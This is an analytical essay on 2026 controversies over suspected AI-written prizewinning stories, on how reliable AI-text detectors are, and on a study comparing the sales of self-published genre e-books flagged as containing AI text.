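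Nazir insists that the story is his own work. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month investigating. According to Farook's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026), it interviewed all the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It did not use detectors, because of concerns about consent and ownership. On 22 June it announced that it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Eight days later it named Nazir the overall winner, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports. Granta has stopped publishing the winners. The foundation has put off opening the 2027 prize until January while it reviews the entry rules, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize*.

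John Edward DeMicoli of Malta, who won the Canada and Europe region, faced the same allegation and denied it. In WhosWho.mt's *Documentary evidence carries far greater weight*, he objects that his accusers tested the published version of his story, but the judges had read his manuscript. Editing had since corrected the grammar, rewritten passages and added explanations, and he says software flagged some of these changes. He also traces several passages, some word for word, to his own publications, which go back to 2010. This evidence is unusually good because ChatGPT can't have written anything he published before it existed, and anyone can compare the texts.

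### The Caine Prize

In October 2026 Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter", a story about a father who quits his civil service job and spends his family's money on exotic fish during hyperinflation. Days later the novelist Vauhini Vara wrote in The Atlantic that the narrator had "all the personality of a chatbot" and that the AI-text detector Pangram had flagged almost the entire story.

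Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his own family's life. Some people were suspicious because the story differed from his earlier work. He replied that writers don't work from "a single fixed template" and may improve a lot in five years (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*).

On 11 November the prize's trustees announced that their review had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood. According to the Caine Prize's *Press*, an independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of four Word drafts, which recorded up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The reviewers also interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and saw documents showing how the story developed between April and June 2025.

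In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), The Atlantic defended its article by saying it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that Pangram was right, because Pangram had rated this story almost 100% AI and all 25 previous winners 100% human. The comparison is useful because most of those winners wrote before ChatGPT existed, but 25 correct results only rule out a false positive rate above about 11%. The stronger argument for Pangram is that it rarely labeled human writing as AI in much larger tests.

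A detector's error rate, even if very low, can't show whether it misjudged a particular story. Metadata can show when someone worked on a document but not where every sentence came from. The reviewers had the drafts and the writer's explanations of them, which nobody running a detector on the published story had.

Under the Caine Prize's new rules for 2027, publishers who submit stories and writers on the shortlist will have to declare any use of AI. Judges will get guidance on raising concerns. Kundizeza said he felt "relieved" (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

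### Who gets accused

NPR reports that the authors in the year's disputes were all nonwhite, and many were Black, though the allegation against DeMicoli shows that critics did not suspect only writers from Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian novelist who was also accused, denies using AI. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award, investigated his novel and then dropped it from their longlist in September. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, called the treatment of these writers racism.

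Bias could come from the software or from the people who use it. Kejera argues that detectors are unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English. The 2023 evidence of this bias predates Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives among texts by non-native speakers. But those findings may not apply to a prizewinning story in Zimbabwean or Trinidadian English, which differs from an essay by someone learning the language.

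A detector with the same error rate for every group can still lead to unequal accusations if people choose unfairly whom to check. Suppose it wrongly flags one human-written story in 200. Critics who check 1,000 human-written stories by African and Caribbean writers will wrongly suspect about five of them. If they check only 100 by British writers, they will probably suspect one or none. The Atlantic's check of earlier Caine winners can't detect this kind of bias, because it covers only one prize. It would be fairer to check the whole shortlist of every major prize and publish all the results, including those that flag nothing.

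Readers' suspicions may be biased too. A critic who expects a certain kind of story from Trinidad may find such a story formulaic and take that as a sign that a machine wrote it. Kejera's essay is subtitled "On the charge of being a postcolonial formula".

### What an AI winner would show

The writers deny using AI and both prizes upheld their awards, so nobody can fairly count these stories as wins for AI. Even a confirmed AI winner would be weak evidence that AI writes as well as people, unless the organisers knew how many AI entries had lost.

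Suppose a contest has five winners and AI wrote 20% of the entries. If the AI entries are as good as the human ones, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will win. If each AI entry is only half as likely to win as a human one, the chance is about 45%. One AI winner therefore does little to show whether the AI entries are as good as the human ones or much weaker.

According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a book of poems by GPT-2 won a national poetry prize in Slovakia in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Two people had trained the model on 2,108 Slovak works, then picked and lightly edited its poems. Few people would conclude from the prize that GPT-2 wrote as well as Slovakia's poets.

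### A prize that allows AI

Japan's Hoshi Award, for short fiction with a scientific idea, publishes the number of entries that used AI as well as the number of winners. The newspaper company Nikkei runs the award, and its rules allow non-humans to enter if they have a guardian or agent whom the organisers can contact. General entries are limited to 10,000 characters, and the judges receive no personal information about entrants.

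For the 2026 Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Award, the organisers recognised 491 of 2,107 entries (23%) as partly created by AI, up from 93 of 1,657 (6%) the year before. Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026) reports that three of the four winners in the general division, including the Grand Prix winner, had used AI in the creative process.

Three of the four winners used AI, compared with 23% of all entries. This fits the idea that AI helped, but it is far from proof. The 2,107 entries include a junior division, and the share of AI-assisted entries may have been higher among adults. If a third of adult entries were AI-assisted, and AI made no difference to the chance of winning, there would still be a one in nine chance that three or more of the four winners had used it. People who use AI may also be keener or more experienced writers.

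Writers who "used AI" also got very different amounts of help from it. Yu reports that Shamizui, who won the Grand Prix for "Genome Tower", apparently used AI only to invent the name of a fictional disease. En Shijima described working with AI as more like "choosing" than writing. Rino Takinouchi started from material by ChatGPT, then corrected confused pronouns, dated phrases and broken logic, changed the ending and added a gene-editing technique to the plot. Takinouchi's story is evidence that a person can turn a model's draft into a prizewinning story, but not that the draft would have won on its own. The repairs suggest that it needed a lot of work.

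An earlier Hoshi prize, in 2022, went to one of 101 stories that Kamome Ashizawa had made with AI in three weeks. According to Yu, Ashizawa had written most of the winning story, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated.

### A cancelled novel

In 2026 Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis concluded that it was largely AI-generated. The author denies using AI to write it. The cancellation was a business decision and does not establish who wrote the book. It also does not show that the book was bad, because Hachette had been willing to publish the same text before the analysis.

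The case is also a poor guide to how AI books do with readers, because it became news. Most people who buy a self-published romance never learn whether AI helped write it.

### Fourteen thousand self-published books

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, published in July 2026, measured how such books sell. Tuhin Chakrabarty, who led the fine-tuning experiment with MFA writers, and three colleagues studied 14,419 genre fiction e-books, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. Nearly all were self-published. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily Amazon sales through June 2026. The sample was random within each genre but left out books that hardly sold. None of the books had a statement about whether they contained AI text.

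The researchers ran the full text of every book through Pangram, which divides a text into passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of passages with any label other than "Human Written". Some of those passages may be a person's work with a model's help, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that a model wrote a quarter of the words. The researchers compared the books' sales, counting only pre-orders and the first 90 days after release so that older books had no advantage.

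| Passages flagged | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Copies per book (none flagged = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 100 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 83 |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 53 |

The last column is calculated from the shares. Books with over 25% of their passages flagged sold about half as many copies, on average, as books with none. Other cutoffs give similar results. Books with over 10% flagged sold 58% as many copies as all other books, and those with over 50% flagged sold 49% as many.

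These books did even worse among bestsellers, making up 20% of the sample but only 10% of the top 5% by early sales. But a few did extremely well. The most successful earned $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year, or about $8 a copy, so it can't have sold only because it was cheap.

### How 12% became 20%

Books with over 25% flagged made up almost none of the sales in early 2023 and about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The 12.1% in the table is lower because it combines launches from the whole period, including the early months when there were few such books. The 20% covers every book in the sample that sold in that quarter.

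AI books may have been getting better, but an increase in their number could also explain this rise. Over the whole period, books in this group sold on average about 55% as many copies as the others. At that rate, the group would reach 20% of sales once it made up 31% of the books on sale, even if no book sold better than before.

Some people have used AI to publish more. One romance author, known as Coral Hart, reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, or about 250 per book. Of 385 authors who kept publishing books with a lot of detected AI text, 287 increased their monthly output.

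The researchers argue that this volume reduces what other authors earn. They report that the catalogue grew 38-fold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. These figures overstate the growth in new releases, because the catalogue count starts from zero in January 2023. If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would still have grown 13-fold, and revenue would have grown less than the catalogue if books sell most of their copies soon after release.

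Comparing launch periods avoids this problem and also shows a decline. Between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025, revenue per book fell in six of eight genre groups. For books with no flagged passages, it fell in seven. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where it rose 35% and where AI text had spread latest and least. This fits the researchers' explanation, but genres differ in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that their comparisons can't establish cause. If their explanation is right, a large number of mediocre books could hurt good writers even if none of those books is better written than theirs.

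### What sales can show about quality

Sales have an advantage over many experiments because buyers spend their own money. Buyers usually don't know that a book contains AI text, so a dislike of the AI label can't explain much of the gap in sales. The results show that tens of thousands of people will buy a book with a lot of detected AI text, but most such books sell worse than their competitors.

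But people buy a book before they read it, going by its cover, description, price and Amazon ranking, and by the author's earlier books. A sale therefore mostly measures how good the buyer expected the book to be. An author who releases dozens of books a year also has less time to promote each one, which could lower sales even if the writing is equally good.

Price probably explains little of the difference between the groups. Books with over 25% flagged earned about 8% less per copy than books with none, so they were slightly cheaper and still sold fewer copies. But the data don't separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers can try a book at no extra cost, so their reading is weaker evidence that anyone thought the book worth paying for.

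Human editing makes the results harder to interpret. The top group can include both a book that nobody reread and a book whose skilled author planned the plot, rejected nine chapters out of ten and rewrote the rest. If the second book sells well, its sales are evidence about that author working with a model, as with Takinouchi's story.

The groups also depend on what Pangram can detect. It missed nearly all the fine-tuned models' excerpts, the AI texts that readers had liked most. If the most skilful users of AI produce text that Pangram misses, their books count as having no AI text, and the table makes AI-assisted books look less successful than they are. False positives mostly affect the middle group, because one wrongly flagged passage is enough to move a human-written novel into it.

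The study also compared the language of bestsellers with that of 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. It measured the share of each book's words that belong to rare expressions, defined as strings of at least five words that appear in no more than five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web, not counting matches with the book itself. One example from an AI book is "The question circled his mind like a vulture".

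| 200 books in each group | Words in rare expressions from other books |
|---|---|
| Bestsellers with over 25% flagged | 41.6% |
| Bestsellers with no flagged passages | 37.2% |
| Books recognised by literary prizes | 19.1% |

On this measure, the human bestsellers are much closer to the AI ones than to the prize books. Literary prize judges and frequent buyers of genre fiction seem to reward different kinds of writing. Reusing phrases doesn't make a book bad, though, and the overlap doesn't prove that anyone copied a particular book.

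Ratings are somewhat better evidence than sales, since people who rate a book have usually read at least part of it. The study cites work by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who ran a detector on 1,000-word previews and found that flagged books had lower ratings and weaker sales. Data on how many readers finish a book, or buy the next in the series, would be better evidence than ratings. Amazon counts the pages that Kindle Unlimited subscribers read, but the sales data in this study don't include those counts separately.
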